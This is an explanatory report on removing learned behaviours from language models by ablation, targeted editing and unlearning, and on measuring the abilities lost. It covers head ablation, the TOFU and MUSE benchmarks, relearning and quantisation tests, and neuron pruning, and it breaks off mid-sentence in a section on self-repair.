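# Removing learned behaviours from neural networks by ablation or targeted editing, and the capabilities lost

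## What ablation and targeted editing do to a network

A neural network computes with numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Training on broad data also teaches it unwanted behaviour. A language model may reproduce private text word for word, write abuse, or explain how to grow a pathogen. Training a new model without the offending data usually costs too much, so researchers alter the finished network. Ablation switches off part of the network by setting that part's contribution to zero or a constant, and leaves all other weights unchanged. Targeted editing computes new values for some of the weights to change one behaviour, with an explicit constraint or training term to preserve other behaviours. Both methods can unintentionally damage other abilities because of how a network stores what it has learned.

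### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, because all the layers communicate through it and it does no computing itself.

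If x is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is

x + (the outputs of the attention heads) + (the output of the feed-forward block),

apart from a rescaling step that most analyses leave out. The attention heads move information between tokens: each head reads from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and writes into the vector of the current one. The heads of a layer run side by side and their outputs simply add up. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, and each neuron has two lists of weights. The neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with the first list (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and passes the total through a non-linear function. The result is one number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its second list, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. The first lists of all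 the neurons together form a weight matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another, and the second lists form another.

Individual entries of the residual stream have no particular meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations or weights that may represent a concept or function spread over many neurons. The dot product of a vector with a direction measures how much of that direction the vector contains.

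### Ablation

A layer's output is a sum, so a researcher can remove one term, small or large, and keep the rest.

| Part cut | What the ablation does |
|---|---|
| A weight | One entry in a weight matrix becomes zero |
| A neuron | The activation stays at zero or at a constant, whatever the input |
| An attention head | The head's whole output becomes zero or a constant at every token |
| A connection | One later part no longer receives the output of one earlier part; all other parts still do |
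| A direction | Every vector x loses its component along one line and becomes x − (x·r)r, where r is a vector of length one on that line |

An ablation can be temporary, applied only while the model runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such interventions, lists this reversibility as an advantage. Pruning is the permanent form of ablation and removes weights, neurons or heads from the stored model. Engineers developed pruning mainly to make networks smaller, so *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) distinguishes it from methods that remove chosen knowledge. This distinction holds when pruning is used for compression, but not when someone chooses which weights to prune by their role in one behaviour.

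The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average over a reference set of inputs and a variation around that average. Replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with the mean removes only the variation. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector on every input. Later layers have adapted to that vector during training, and zeroing the head removes it even on inputs where the head did nothing useful. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zeroing as the more aggressive choice for this reason, and in its experiments a stripped-down model needed more of its parts to keep performing well when the removed parts were set to zero. A fall in accuracy after zeroing therefore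 combines the effect of losing a function with the effect of giving later layers an unfamiliar input. Zero and the mean are the common choices, but some researchers substitute the part's output on a different, randomly drawn input.

Ablating a few attention heads can greatly reduce one skill with little effect on general performance. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. To find the heads that a skill depends on, a step known as localisation, they switched off random groups of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted a regression that assumes only a few heads matter. This took as few as 100 evaluations, whereas testing heads one at a time takes 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then zeroed the top five heads. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,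 Llama 3.1 8B lost 40.6 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 60.5, while each model's average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. The method was less effective at removing programming ability, with Llama 3.1 8B losing only 11.7 points on a coding test.

Those figures slightly overstate how well the method works. The search also found heads that many tasks depend on, and Bair and colleagues filtered them out before measuring. The four general benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so they give little information about free writing. The five heads are necessary for the skill but not sufficient, since a model that kept its task-specific heads and lost most of the others performed poorly. Other parts of a network may also take over some of an ablated part's function, an effect called self-repair.

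### Targeted editing

The first form of targeted editing is a closed-form update. The editor picks one weight matrix and one input vector, specifies the output that input should produce, and solves an equation for the new matrix without a training loop. In the simplest case the change has rank one, so it adds the same vector to every output, scaled by how much the input resembles the chosen one.

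The second form is further training on two sets of examples. Performance should fall on the forget set and stay the same on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues write the general recipe as a sum to minimise:

(target loss) + λ × (preservation loss).

The target loss measures how far the unwanted behaviour is from the desired result, and the preservation loss measures how much the model's behaviour on other data has changed. λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. A mask can restrict the update to certain layers, heads or neurons.

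The crudest target term, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. Lizzo and Heck describe it as notoriously unstable in large models and often harmful to unrelated abilities. Later methods therefore add a retain term, which often penalises any change in the model's predicted probabilities on retain data. Others change the target term itself. Negative preference optimisation, for instance, trains the model to disfavour the forget-set answers, and slows the decline towards general failure.

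The older name for this failure is catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by further changes to the weights. A training step computed on the forget set contains no information about the model's French or arithmetic, but it changes every weight that those abilities share with the target behaviour. The retain term supplies some of that information, but only about abilities that the retain set exercises.

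### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a weight matrix is the two-dimensional identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The unwanted behaviour depends on the input (1,0), called the target. An ability that should survive depends on another input, (0.6,0.8), called the bystander. The bystander has length one, and its dot product with the target is 0.6.

Ablation sets the first column of the matrix to zero. The target then goes to (0,0), as intended, but the bystander goes to (0,0.8), losing everything it shared with the target.

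An editor might instead want the input (1,0) to produce (0,1), with the output for (0,1) left unchanged. A rank-one edit does this by adding to each output the vector (−1,1) multiplied by the input's first coordinate. The output for (1,0) becomes (1,0) + (−1,1) = (0,1), and the output for (0,1) stays the same because that input's first coordinate is 0. But the edit also changes the output for (0.6,0.8), which it wasn't meant to affect, to (0.6,0.8) + (−0.6,0.6) = (0,1.4).

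The edit moved the bystander's output by about 0.85 and the ablation moved it by 0.6, because the edit moved the target's output further. In both cases, the bystander's output moves 0.6 times as far as the target's, where 0.6 is the overlap between the two inputs. Only inputs at right angles to the target are unaffected. The larger change is therefore no evidence that editing is the more disruptive method. If the editor had asked for (0,0) as the new output, the edited matrix would be identical to the ablated one.

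The editor could protect the bystander, but only by damaging an input that was safe before. A matrix that sends (1,0) to (0,1) and leaves (0.6,0.8) unchanged must send (0,1) to (0.75,0.25). In two dimensions, an editor can choose the outputs for two independent inputs, and those determine all the others. The formulas for rewriting facts in real models include safeguards that favour the most common inputs, but they face the same limit on how much one matrix can hold fixed.

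### Why overlap is normal

Ablating or editing one function can damage others because functions in a trained network seldom have directions at right angles to one another. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept can be spread over many neurons.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data with more features than the networks had dimensions, in one case five features in two dimensions. When features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which a non-linear step has to filter out. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, superposition is worthwhile when few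 features are active at once, so that most of the potential interference never occurs, and when the task tolerates small errors.

Large models are under strong pressure to represent several features in the same dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have an overlap of around 0.016, so one small edit would barely affect a typical unrelated concept. But the concepts in a trained model are not random directions, and abilities closely related to the target probably overlap with it far more. Small disturbances also accumulate when a method changes thousands of weights.

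The cause of polysemantic neurons is not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that their existence does not by itself show that superposition is the cause. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) supports this with a mathematical result showing that random starting weights alone can produce such neurons, even when there are more neurons than features. The cause makes little difference to somebody removing a behaviour. Removing a neuron that serves two functions harms both, and removing only a few of the many neurons that serve one function leaves much of it working.

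The attention heads that Bair and colleagues had filtered out also affected many abilities at once. Zeroing a single head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. When asked for various pieces of code, the damaged model kept returning a function that tests for prime numbers. In two smaller Llama models, scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity depended on the same one or two heads as scores on a broad test of academic knowledge. Ablating one of these heads brought both scores close to random guessing. Both tests are multiple-choice, and they suspect that the shared heads handle this format. An experimenter who looked only at the hazard questions could have mistaken the drop for the removal of dangerous knowledge.

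### Ablation masks that come from training

Ablation is harder to distinguish from editing when training chooses what to cut. A researcher can multiply the output of each neuron or head by a number between zero and one and train only these numbers, with one loss term for the forget set and one for the retain set. At the end, each number becomes zero or one. This report counts such methods as ablation because they only switch parts off and leave the surviving weights unchanged, although the retain term explicitly protects other behaviour, as in editing. The mask in Zhang and colleagues' recipe instead marks the weights that may take new values, so the result is an edit. A method that prunes first and then retrains the remaining parts does both, so its results should not be credited to pruning alone.

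### The dispute over "unlearning"

Papers use "unlearning" for both ablation and targeted editing, and in 2026 two groups proposed incompatible rules for using the word. Both groups start from a formal standard that came out of privacy law, under which people may demand the deletion of their data. Deletion meets the standard when the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, called the forget set.

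*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes using "machine unlearning" only for this. It treats making a model refuse harmful requests, lowering the probability of a passage, and overwriting a fact as separate aims that need separate names. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls the privacy standard "untraining" and keeps "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, of which the forget set holds only samples. The reference model for unlearning is then one trained without any example of that behaviour.

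A model retrained without fifty of the million insults in its training set will still insult people. A method that changes almost nothing therefore succeeds if the goal is to match that retrained model, but fails if the goal is to stop the insults.

The choice also affects what counts as damage. Yoon and colleagues consider a model that became better at mathematics by training on solutions its makers had no right to use. If a model retrained without those solutions lacks the improvement, a properly unlearned model must lose it too, however useful it was, and that loss does not count as damage. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not apply to very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because these may come from so many training examples that there is no definite subset to leave out.

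Both papers are right that a model's failure to answer test questions proves neither kind of removal, but neither paper's use of "unlearning" has become standard. Lizzo and Heck's survey applies the word even to systems that leave the weights untouched and steer the output with a second model. Here, "unlearning" covers any method intended to remove the effect of chosen training data or a chosen ability, while the more exact terms, "ablation" and "targeted editing", describe what a method does to the weights.

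## How capability losses are measured

A capability loss is a drop in performance on anything other than the behaviour to be removed. No test can cover all of a model's other abilities, so researchers use a few tests, each of which misses some kinds of damage. The measured loss also means little without a measure of how much of the behaviour was removed, because a method that left the model unchanged would cause no loss.

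### Retain sets and neighbouring material

The easiest check is to measure accuracy on the retain set. This detects broad damage and shows whether the training term meant to protect those examples worked, but it doesn't test abilities that the retain set leaves out. Testing on new questions of the same kind shows whether the protection extends beyond the exact training examples, though it still covers only the same abilities.

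Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark that measures how much removing some knowledge damages other knowledge, from closely related to more distant. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are fictional, they could not have appeared in a model's earlier training data, so the experimenters control exactly what it learns about them. They fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, who form the forget set. The remaining authors form the retain set, and two further sets contain questions about real authors and general facts.

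Maini and colleagues removed knowledge of ten fictitious authors from Llama-2-7B with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The damage was greater for knowledge closer to what was removed. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones dropped sharply for the retained fictitious authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts, so testing only world facts would have shown almost no loss.

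Capability losses are easiest to detect by testing the model on harmless material closely related to the target. For a model that should no longer explain how to grow a pathogen, that material is ordinary microbiology. The RWKU benchmark, which covers 200 famous people, has 13,131 questions about what a model should forget and 11,379 about neighbouring facts (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, 2026). Deciding where the target ends is difficult. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting bomb-making covers only the instructions or also the chemistry behind them. The answer determines whether a lower chemistry score counts as a capability loss or as successful removal.

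TOFU scores a model on each of three test sets by the probability it assigns to the right answer, the word overlap between its written answer and the right one, and the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones. It combines the nine scores into one figure, called model utility, using a harmonic mean, because an ordinary mean can hide a failure on one test set. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, their ordinary mean is 0.81 but their harmonic mean is 0.31.

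### Perplexity on ordinary text

Perplexity needs no questions and no answer key. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)),

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. It catches collapse and any broad loss of fluency.

Perplexity misses capability losses that affect few tokens. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in a thousand, and an edit makes the right digit 150 times less likely. The average log loss rises by log(150)/1,000, or about 0.005, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.05. Few readers would notice this change, even though the model can no longer add. Capability losses confined to arithmetic and rare facts occur notably when researchers remove memorised text.

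Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, so each prediction starts from correct earlier words. When a model generates its own text, it must continue from any mistakes it has made. Perplexity and word overlap can therefore give conflicting results for the same model, as they do in work on toxic text.

### Benchmark suites and hidden losses

A suite such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, covers far more ground. It has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, and papers usually report one average. Suppose an edit wipes out a subject that has 100 questions, so that accuracy there falls by 30 points, from 55% to the 25% that guessing among four options would give. The model now gets 30 more questions wrong, and its overall score falls by

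30 / 14,042 ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21 points.

The sampling error of a score is the amount by which it would typically vary if the test had drawn other questions of the same kind. For a score p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a score near 60% gives

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 14,042) ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41 points.

Losing the whole subject lowers the average by about half the sampling error of a single score. Treating the two models' scores as independent gives a larger sampling error for the difference between them, about 0.58 points.

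The original and edited models answer the same questions, so their scores are not independent. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that only the original model gets right, c the number that only the edited model gets right, and n the total number of questions. The score falls by (b − c)/n, with a sampling error of roughly √(b + c)/n. If the edit turns 30 right answers wrong on a test of about 14,000 questions and changes no others, the error is 0.04 points, less than a fifth of the fall. If the two models were equally good, the chance of all 30 differences going against the edited one would be about one in a billion.

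Real edits also change many borderline answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If another 400 answers change, 200 in each direction, the error rises to 0.15 points and the fall of 0.21 can no longer be clearly distinguished from noise. Pairing helps most when nearly all of the models' other answers match.

Reporting scores by subject is the better remedy. In the damaged subject, the 30-point fall is more than four times its sampling error, even without pairing. But testing many subjects risks false alarms. With 57 subjects, about three would show a "significant" change at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so a modest fall in one subject needs checking on new questions.

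A test's format also affects the measured loss. A multiple-choice score can collapse because the model can no longer handle lettered options, which seems to have happened when Bair and colleagues ablated a single attention head.

### Reading what the model writes

Sampled text can show failures that scores on fixed answers miss. After two passes through the forget set with one of the TOFU methods, Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's plans with a sentence that ended in the word "running" three times in a row. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish on all four question sets, even from methods that trained on retain data. They also found that written answers could get worse while the probability of the right answer held steady. The right answer can also lose probability but remain the most likely, in which case the written reply stays the same.

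Chat tests can reveal large losses that a narrow test does not detect. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on number puzzles with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy fixed example answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. When they instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, on the same puzzles, the win rate was 42.0%. Both procedures add a skill instead of removing one, but they change the weights through further training, as some removal methods do.

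People can read only a small sample, so most papers score text automatically, commonly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the reply in the same order. A correct reply in different words can therefore score low. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the question is whom the prison Azkaban holds and the reference answer is "magical criminals", but a reply about wizards and witches who have committed crimes scores only 0.12. Such low scores exaggerate the capability loss on retain questions and the removal on forget questions. Qian and colleagues instead use another language model as the judge, though they acknowledge that its verdicts may differ from people's.

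### Distance from the original model

Each of these instruments requires somebody to guess which abilities might suffer. A distance between the old and new models might make the guess unnecessary. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = the sum over outputs y of π₀(y) × log(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of y under the original and the changed model. It is zero when the two agree and grows large when the changed model almost rules out outputs that used to be likely.

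Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) tested whether this distance predicts forgetting when a model learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measured its older abilities on six benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their older abilities.

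To find the reason, the researchers used a three-layer network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone, and its accuracy on clothing fell. A curve fitted to the KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in the drop in clothing accuracy (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71.

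The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than the divergence did, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure, so a small edit may still cause forgetting. Changes in activations predicted it no better. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels for the digits would require the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the divergence matters more than the training algorithm.

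Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks (a linear R² of about 0.27). When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU questions, the version with a divergence of 39.3 lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while the version with a divergence of 48.4 lost only 28.9. They estimated the divergence from 100 examples and pooled very different tasks, which may partly explain why the link was weaker. On this evidence, KL divergence can be used to distinguish gentle training from rough training, but not to reliably rank two methods that are close.

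Neither study removed anything, and the measure is harder to interpret after a removal. The model is supposed to diverge on the forget set, so a distance measured there mixes the intended change with the damage. The distance is easier to interpret on retain data, but some methods, including the one behind the "running" sentence, minimise that same distance during training.

### Comparing methods at matched removal

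Every method has a setting that makes it stronger: more training steps, a higher learning rate, more neurons cut. Turning it up usually increases both the removal and the loss, so each method traces a curve. Many comparisons report a single point from each curve, which can mislead. Take two imaginary methods:

| Method and setting | Behaviour removed | Points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild | 60% | 1 |
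| A, strong | 90% | 9 |
| B | 90% | 4 |

When both methods remove 90% of the behaviour, A does more than twice as much damage as B. The mild version of A looks less damaging than B, but it removes less of the behaviour. If A could never reach 90%, the comparison could only go up to the highest level of removal both methods reach, and A's limit would itself be a result.

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) plots such curves for TOFU. Progress along a curve can reverse. In the original TOFU experiments, two methods lost a great deal of utility as forgetting improved, then regained utility as the forgetting weakened, so their ranking depends on when the experimenter stops.

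Researchers can also fix the loss and compare the removal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by blending the weights from before and after unlearning:

(1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights.

One way to compare unlearning methods is to blend the weights of the original and edited models, lower the edited model's share (α) until performance on other data returns to a set level, and then measure how much of the target remains. In one example, gradient ascent had removed more of the target and negative preference optimisation had preserved more of the other capabilities, so neither was clearly better. When both were adjusted to equal retention, negative preference optimisation removed more. Careful tuning could also make some older methods perform better than newer ones. *GRU* (2025) applies the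 same blending at retention levels of 85%, 90% and 95%.

Comparing methods at equal capability loss suits a developer with a firm limit on acceptable damage, while comparing them at equal removal suits one who must remove the behaviour. However, neither method produced the blended model by itself, and two models with equal scores on one retain set may have lost different capabilities that the set doesn't test.

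Pass marks are less informative than the measured losses because they group very different results together. *CALIBURN* (2026) compares methods with RMU, an established method that scrambles a model's internal state on hazardous text. It counts a method as satisfactory if it achieves over 80% of RMU's removal and reduces utility by no more than 15%. A method with 81% of RMU's removal and a 14% loss of utility therefore gets the same pass as one with all of RMU's removal and a 1% loss.

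### Retraining without the forget data

Matched removal still requires a measure of removal, and the ideal score is that of a model retrained without the forget data. Such a model would still guess some answers correctly and use many of the expected words, so its word overlap would be above zero. Yoon and colleagues point out that refusing every question can push the overlap towards zero while moving the model away from this reference. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that several methods produced models with far less overlap on TOFU's forget set than a retrained model, and took this as a sign that these models' replies were mostly nonsense.

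TOFU avoids full retraining because its invented authors enter the model only during a short fine-tuning run. Repeating that run without the authors to be forgotten produces a retain-only model for comparison. For each question about the forgotten authors, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a rephrased right one. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retain-only model. The p-value is the "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means that the two distributions differ significantly.

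None of the four methods reached a forget quality, measured as a p-value, of 0.05 when removing two authors. Some did with larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* later reported 0.99 for two authors by training a second model on the forget set and subtracting its output scores from the first model's, without changing the first model's weights. A weakness of the p-value is that it depends on the number of questions. Two authors account for 40 questions and twenty for 400, so the same difference between models gives a higher forget quality on the smaller set.

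MUSE, a 2024 benchmark by Shi and colleagues, uses real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news. It tests six things: word-for-word recall, knowledge of the content, traces that reveal whether a passage was in the training data, general usefulness, performance with larger forget sets, and performance after repeated removal requests. According to Yoon and colleagues, only the test for traces compares the resulting model directly with a retrained one. For recall and knowledge, MUSE treats lower word overlap as better, which again favours methods that remove more than retraining would.

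In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined TOFU, MUSE and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in one framework with nine methods and 16 metrics, and released more than 450 models. To test the metrics, they trained 30 models that had seen the forget information and 30 that had not, then measured how often each metric gave the higher score to a model that had seen it. On this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, word overlap scored 0.79, extraction strength 0.92, and TOFU's ratio of wrong to right answers 0.95.

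Extraction strength measures how little of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If five tokens of a 20-token answer are enough, the score is 0.75. Wang and colleagues recommended it after attacking unlearned models in four ways, because its scores before and after the attacks had a more linear relationship than those of the other metrics they tested.

The comparison of methods on TOFU shows why the reference matters. A higher number in the forgetting column means the model remembers less of the forget set. The privacy column shows how closely the model resembles the retain-only model in tests for traces of training data.

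| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of negative preference optimisation | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Gradient difference forgets three times as much as the reference and is the easiest method to detect with the privacy tests. SimNPO ranks first overall because the amount it forgets is close to the reference. Dorna and colleagues gave every method 27 tuning trials, but they warn that combining the scores differently produces a very different ranking.

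### Relearning

Because failing the forget questions doesn't prove removal, researchers also train the model a little further and watch how quickly the behaviour returns. Any model improves when it trains on the answers, so the right comparison is again with a model that never had them. Dorna and colleagues use the ratio

(gain of the retain-only model) / (gain of the unlearned model),

capped at one. If the retain-only model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, and the extra speed is evidence that something remained.

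The ratio is applied to models that count as unlearned under a given metric. Word overlap scored 0.48 and extraction strength 0.68, so models that pass either metric can still relearn too quickly. Further training on material without the answers is a cleaner test, because any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights. Quantisation is a cleaner test for the same reason, since it only rounds the weights to fewer digits and adds no information. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than fast relearning is that it remains, because longer training or different data might still recover it. This matters most for hazardous scientific knowledge, where anyone who has the weights can run the test.

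### Forgetting, robustness and utility together

Qian and colleagues combined several of these checks in their 2026 benchmark. They applied six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They asked for each fact directly and also asked questions that require it as a step in reasoning. For example, a model that should have forgotten a man's French citizenship might be asked which continent his country of citizenship is in. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall in accuracy from the original model.

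The change in accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. One method subtracts the weight change that fine-tuning on the forget set would produce. In Llama, it cut accuracy by 63.5% on questions that chain two facts, but by 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Another method, which shifts attention away from important words, raised accuracy on one type of question by more than half.

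Qian and colleagues tried to recover answers that models had been trained to forget by sampling replies at random, repeating key words in the question, and quantising the weights. Quantisation alone restored 85.7% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed in Llama. It restored none of those that PALU, a method that makes the first words of an answer unpredictable, had suppressed in Qwen3-32B.

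No method did well on forgetting, robustness and utility together on any model or dataset tested. In the Wikidata tests, PALU made the removed facts hard to recover from Llama but halved the model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. With RMU, Llama kept 99.2% of its original score, but most of the facts RMU suppressed came back.

The finding that no method excels at all three is better supported than any ranking of the six methods. The methods were not compared at equal levels of removal. RMU cut Llama's accuracy on direct questions by only 22%, so its high utility may reflect how little it removed. PALU's forgetting on Llama is given in the text as 93.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by question type, where it reaches 21.0% on direct questions and at most 80.6% on any other type. Because Big-Bench Hard is the only measure of utility, a method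 could also have erased facts closely related to the forget set without lowering its utility score.

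## Programming ability removed by pruning neurons

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) use programming to test selective pruning, which permanently ablates the neurons that matter more to one skill than to everything else. They chose programming because it is a broad skill with plenty of text to test it on, and because removing it from a research model harms nobody. They expect the method to work on riskier skills too, such as manipulation.

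### How selective pruning picks its neurons

Most neurons have activations at or near zero on most tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as the default and assume that a neuron contributes information when its activation moves away from zero. They tried four measures of a neuron's importance to a dataset. In these measures, z is the neuron's activation on one token, and each average is over all tokens in the dataset.

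| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Frequency | share of tokens with z > 0 |
| Mean size | average of z, ignoring its sign |
| Root mean square | √(average of z²) |
| Standard deviation | √(average of (z − mean of z)²) |

Mean size worked most reliably, so the main results use it. Each neuron then gets a score:

(importance on the forget set) / (importance on the retain set + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean size of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on prose scores about 6. One with 3.0 on code and 2.0 on prose scores only 1.5, so it survives longer, although it is five times as active on code.

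The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on samples of both sets, about 100,000 tokens, and record each neuron's importance.
2. Rank the neurons by score.
3. Take the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores and set their incoming and outgoing weights to zero.
4. Measure accuracy on both sets, then start again from the first step with the pruned model.

After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons remain. A developer would stop much earlier, but pruning every neuron gives the full curve of removal against loss. Pruning doesn't change the surviving weights. The experiments ran on a single RTX 4090 graphics card.

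### The price of removing code

The forget set was GitHub code in many languages. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without the parts labelled as GitHub. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned three families of text generators, OPT, Galactica and Pythia, in sizes from about 125 million to 7 billion weights. They also pruned RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words. Accuracy here means the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

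In all four model families, accuracy fell further on code than on general text. The largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion weights, had lost about 35% of its accuracy on code when it had lost 5% on general text, and about 80% on code when it had lost about 20% on general text. The early rounds of pruning were more selective. Up to the 5% mark, the model lost about 7% on code for each 1% it lost on general text, but from there to the 20% mark it lost only 3% on code for each 1%.

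The same model looks worse when measured by perplexity, which had doubled on general text by the time it had risen 64-fold on code.

An 80% drop in code accuracy probably means the model lost more than programming skill. The smaller OPT-1.3B starts at 70% accuracy on code, and if the 6.7-billion-weight model starts near that level, it ends near 14%. Much of code consists of brackets, line breaks and other routine tokens, so a model at 14% must be getting many of those wrong too. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in that format. They also did not test arithmetic or reasoning in this experiment, so losses in particular skills may be larger than the 20% average.

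### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and whole heads

Pochinkov and Schoots ran the same procedure on attention neurons. An attention neuron is one entry of the vector that an attention head computes before a final matrix maps it to the residual stream. They compared the two types of neuron by the largest gap between the drop in code accuracy and the drop in general accuracy at any point in the 50 rounds.

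| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons are the better target in every model family except Pythia, where the two targets do equally well. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step, explains the difference, because Pythia is the only one of the four families trained without it. They had expected dropout to create redundant copies of each function and make skills harder to separate, but they now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised. The families also differ in their training data and architecture, so the explanation needs a test on models that differ only in dropout. If it holds, developers could make a skill easier to remove by changing how they train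 the model.

Pruning whole attention heads was much less selective than pruning feed-forward neurons. On a more lenient accuracy measure that skips the 50 most common tokens, the largest gap after 20 rounds was 15.1 for heads (in OPT-1.3B) and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons. This is consistent with Bair and colleagues' ablation of attention heads, which removed far less programming ability than mathematical ability.

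Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from prose, probably because programming languages share many features. A neuron that responds to brackets, indentation or variable names is useful in many languages, so its importance is high on both the Python and general code sets, and its score stays near one. Few neurons therefore score as specific to Python, and pruning soon removes neurons that every language needs. The test also overstates the damage to general coding ability, because the general code set includes Python and some of the measured loss is intended.

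### Why the pruning goes in rounds

A ranking computed on the intact network can go out of date once pruning begins, because other parts may take over the work of the ablated ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They looked at the logit of the model's top answer, which is the token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. For each layer they compared two quantities:

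- the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to that logit
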